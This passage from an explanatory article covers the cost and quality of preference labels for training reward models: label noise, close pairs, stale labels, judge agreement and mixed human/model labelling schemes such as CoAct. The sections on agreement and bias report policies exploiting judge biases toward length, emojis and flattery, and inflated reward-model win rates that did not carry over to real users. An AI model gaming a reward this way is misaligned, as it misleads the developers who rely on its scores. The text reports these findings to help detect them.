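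The terms of the formula also affect one another. Anthropic's best-of-sixteen model responded more slowly because it generated more samples, so Bai and colleagues raised the crowdworkers' pay, which made each label more expensive.

Delays in collecting human labels can rule out an update schedule. Google DeepMind's uncertainty-guided method updates the model after every 64 labels. At one batch of 64 human labels per week, collecting 20,000 would take six years. To keep up with the method, people would have to label continuously while the model trains. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports a step towards this at a customer-support service, where collecting labels separately and updating the models had taken three months. Forty support agents each labelled about 11 cases a day while helping customers, and handled as much work as colleagues who did no labelling. At that rate, the 5,000 cases they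 labelled would take about 12 working days.

### Close pairs

As a policy improves, its responses become harder to tell apart. *Llama 2* reports that near-ties became more common from batch to batch. Annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was, and the next table shows the percentage of their choices that Meta's reward models predicted.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness | Safety |
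|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

People also agree with one another less on close pairs, so the low figures are not due to the reward models alone. At Anthropic, the reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the early model, 70% on best-of-sixteen comparisons and 67% on those from the weekly loop. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest level of preference, so Anthropic paid for some labels it never used.

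In theory, close pairs can be the most informative, because their outcome is hard to predict. That argument allows for the errors that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but annotators also misread answers and click the wrong button. If such mistakes reverse a fraction ε of the labels at random, a proof in *CoAct* shows that each label keeps at most

(1 − 2ε)²

of its information. With 30% reversed, a label on a toss-up keeps 16%. It is then still six times as informative as an error-free label on a pair with a reward gap of 5, if the responses differ equally in their features. Random mistakes do even more damage to predictable pairs. With only 10% reversed, a label on the pair with a gap of 5 keeps 4.5% of its information, because the rare upsets that reveal the size of the gap are lost among the mistakes.

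Systematic errors are a stronger reason to be wary of close pairs, because a judge's bias has the most influence on which answer wins when the two are close in quality. Suppose a judge treats the longer answer as if its reward were 0.5 higher. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the longer answer's reward is really 5 higher, its win rate only rises from 99.3% to 99.6%.

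Buying several labels for each pair reduces random noise, but it may be a poor use of money for training data. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair, trained reward models on different versions of the data, and tested them on pairs where all three people had agreed. Accuracy was 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs, 71.0% for one trained on a single randomly chosen label per pair, and 70.6% for one trained on all three labels, including contradictory ones.

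The extra labels mattered more for testing. On test pairs with one random label each, the same three models scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, compared with 59.0% before this training. On unanimous test pairs, the gain was about four points. A developer could therefore buy one label for each training pair and several for each test pair. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks that require factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too.

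Many noisy comparisons can produce a reliable ranking. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. Yang and colleagues found that single comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time. Combining the comparisons for each task, about 51 on average, gave a ranking that correlated with the intended one at 0.91.

### Stale labels

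Nie and colleagues also measured how well a reward model trained on older labels predicts newer ones. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on replies to logged conversations. Each row is a reward model trained on all labels up to a given batch, and each column is a test batch.

| Trained on labels up to | September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
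| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 57.2% on the next batch, less than a month later. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves instead of reading logged conversations, accuracy on later batches was between 50% and 55%, close to chance.

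Changes in the policy probably explain only part of the benefit. If they explained all of it, the September model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one, because the policy had changed more by December, but it did about equally well on both. Each batch may also have had its own mix of users, topics and annotators. If so, a developer who collects new labels from the same policy might see some of the same benefit, though Meta's figures aren't enough to tell how much.

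Older labels did no harm in this experiment. On each earlier batch, the December model, trained on all the labels, roughly matched or beat the model trained when that batch was new. A developer can therefore keep old labels for the reward model, as Meta did for Llama 3, but should not expect them to predict preferences between the latest responses.

Labels lose some of their value if the team isn't ready to use them. Lambert warns that data often goes stale if it doesn't fit into an existing training pipeline. Buyers can't always postpone delivery, because suppliers schedule specialists in mathematics and programming weeks in advance.

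### Agreement and bias

Human labels are an imperfect standard. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. Studies from 2026 used Cohen's kappa to measure how well judge models agree with people, though on tasks other than choosing between two responses. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

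*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tested judges of advice on software design. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covered ratings of emotional support, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether chatbot responses broke given rules.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Design advice | 0.72 | 0.48 (GPT-5.4), 0.59 (GPT-5.5) |
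| Emotional support | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Broken rules | within 0.05 of the judge's | 0.71 |

A model judge can come close to human agreement on some tasks and fall well short on others. In the study of emotional support, the judges agreed with the average of two experts more closely than lay raters did. The lay raters' kappa was between 0.41 and 0.53. If the goal is to match experts, untrained people might therefore give worse labels than a model. Averaging the experts' ratings removes some of their individual errors, so the judges' figures are not directly comparable with the agreement between the experts.

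Random disagreement matters less when labels are cheap. Even if a judge's labels on toss-ups kept only 16% of their information, about six of them would replace one error-free label, at a cost of six cents. But extra labels do not remove bias. GPT-5.4 initially approved 43% of the design advice it should have rejected. A one-sentence instruction to judge more conservatively raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, still far below the experts' 0.72.

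Human labelers have biases too. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check web links, so they often preferred answers containing links that did not work. Nie and colleagues tried to use free feedback from Meta's users, such as a thumbs-up. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when the model asked a useful clarifying question, and often gave one at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Meta used models of this feedback only to help select training examples, because a policy trained directly on it could learn to be wordy and flattering.

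Training amplifies a judge's small biases, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. For example, Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version higher than the previous one 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, a higher rate than for any successful version, but 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When Meta released the twelfth version, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and its replies contained many more emojis. Meta now treats win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

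A second judge can help detect this. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. A policy trained on one model's scores also improved on the other's for about 150,000 training samples, after which the two scores diverged.

Correcting the judge may not be enough. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the model couldn't reward emoji use. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had picked up emoji use from earlier messages in the conversations, and that developers also need to clean those messages.

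### Dividing the labels between people and models

A developer can buy a few expert labels and use them to train a cheaper labeller. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT as the expert. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts, and GPT scored 1,700 of the responses. The researchers trained a second Llama model to imitate these scores and used it to score the rest. They then used DPO to train the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

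The policy gained 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 1.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the responses for GPT to score were picked at random. Training the policy directly on GPT's 1,700 scores gained less than 0.1. GPT's scores were therefore more useful for training a labeller than for training the policy directly, in line with DeepMind's better results with a separate reward model. Choosing varied responses for GPT to score added at most 0.4 points on these two tests, which is within the spread between runs on AlpacaEval. Buying 4,800 scores instead of 1,700 lowered the gain on AlpacaEval to 0.9 points, although it made the labeller more accurate.

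Human labels still helped in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where people checked a small part of the data and guided the models that labelled the rest. Human checking raised the reward model's score by 2.3 points over the initial version, the largest gain from any single step. Showing the labelling model similar examples that people had checked added 0.9 points compared with labelling without them.

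*CoAct* lets the policy label some of its own responses. In each of four rounds, it works as follows.

1. The policy answers each problem eight times. A response with the most common final answer counts as preferred, and one with the least common answer as rejected.
2. An oracle, meaning a trusted labeller, checks 300 pairs. Half are those where the most common answer was least common. The other half are pairs where the policy was consistent but the problem differs most from ones the oracle has already confirmed.
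3. The policy keeps its own labels for the remaining consistent pairs. It also writes new problems modelled on those it got right, and labels them in the same way.
4. DPO, with an added term that makes preferred responses more likely, trains on everything.

The second half of the oracle's budget goes to pairs suspected of being confidently mislabeled. In the final round with Llama 3, 83% to 87% of these pairs were in fact mislabeled, so the rule for finding them works well.

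The next table shows the percentage of problems solved after four rounds (1,200 oracle labels). The existing rules use entropy, margin or both.

| Model | Problems | Before training | Random choice | Best existing rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
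| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct led the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.8 points, less than the four to eight points stated in the paper's introduction. The physics test has 156 problems, so its standard error is about three to four points, and CoAct's lead there could be due to chance.

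The gain seems to come from the additional data, not from which pairs went to the oracle. When Llama 3 trained only on the pairs that the oracle had checked, it solved 36.4% of GSM8K, 12.0% of MATH and 13.5% of the physics problems, less than with the best existing rule on all three. The full method trained on between 865 and 1,792 pairs per round, while the alternatives used only the oracle's 300 pairs.

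Under the paper's theorem, N oracle labels and M of the policy's own labels are together worth N + M(1 − 2ε)² oracle labels, where ε is the fraction of the policy's labels that are wrong. In the first round on GSM8K, Llama 3 had 300 oracle labels and 565 of its own. GPT-5 agreed with about 80% of the labels from the consistency rule, and if the other 20% were wrong, the mixture would be worth about 500 oracle labels. But the formula is only an upper bound, and the proof treats it as the actual value. The proof also assumes that errors are random, which isn't true of a model that repeatedly makes the same mistake.

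The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. Withholding those answers made little difference, and the paper concludes that strong models can replace people, but the experiment didn't test human labelling. Counting final answers works only when responses have a short answer to compare. On the two mathematics sets, the policy generates 13,400 responses per round, or about 45 for each oracle label. If a response costs $0.001, generating them adds less than five cents to a $5 human label but makes a $0.01 judge label more than five times as expensive.

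Sending people the cases where a model is inconsistent may also be less useful when there are no known answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how language models and experts sort texts into categories. The experts agreed 93% of the time where the models agreed with one another, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If the same holds for preferences, a scheme like CoAct would spend its human budget on the pairs where a single person's label is least reliable.
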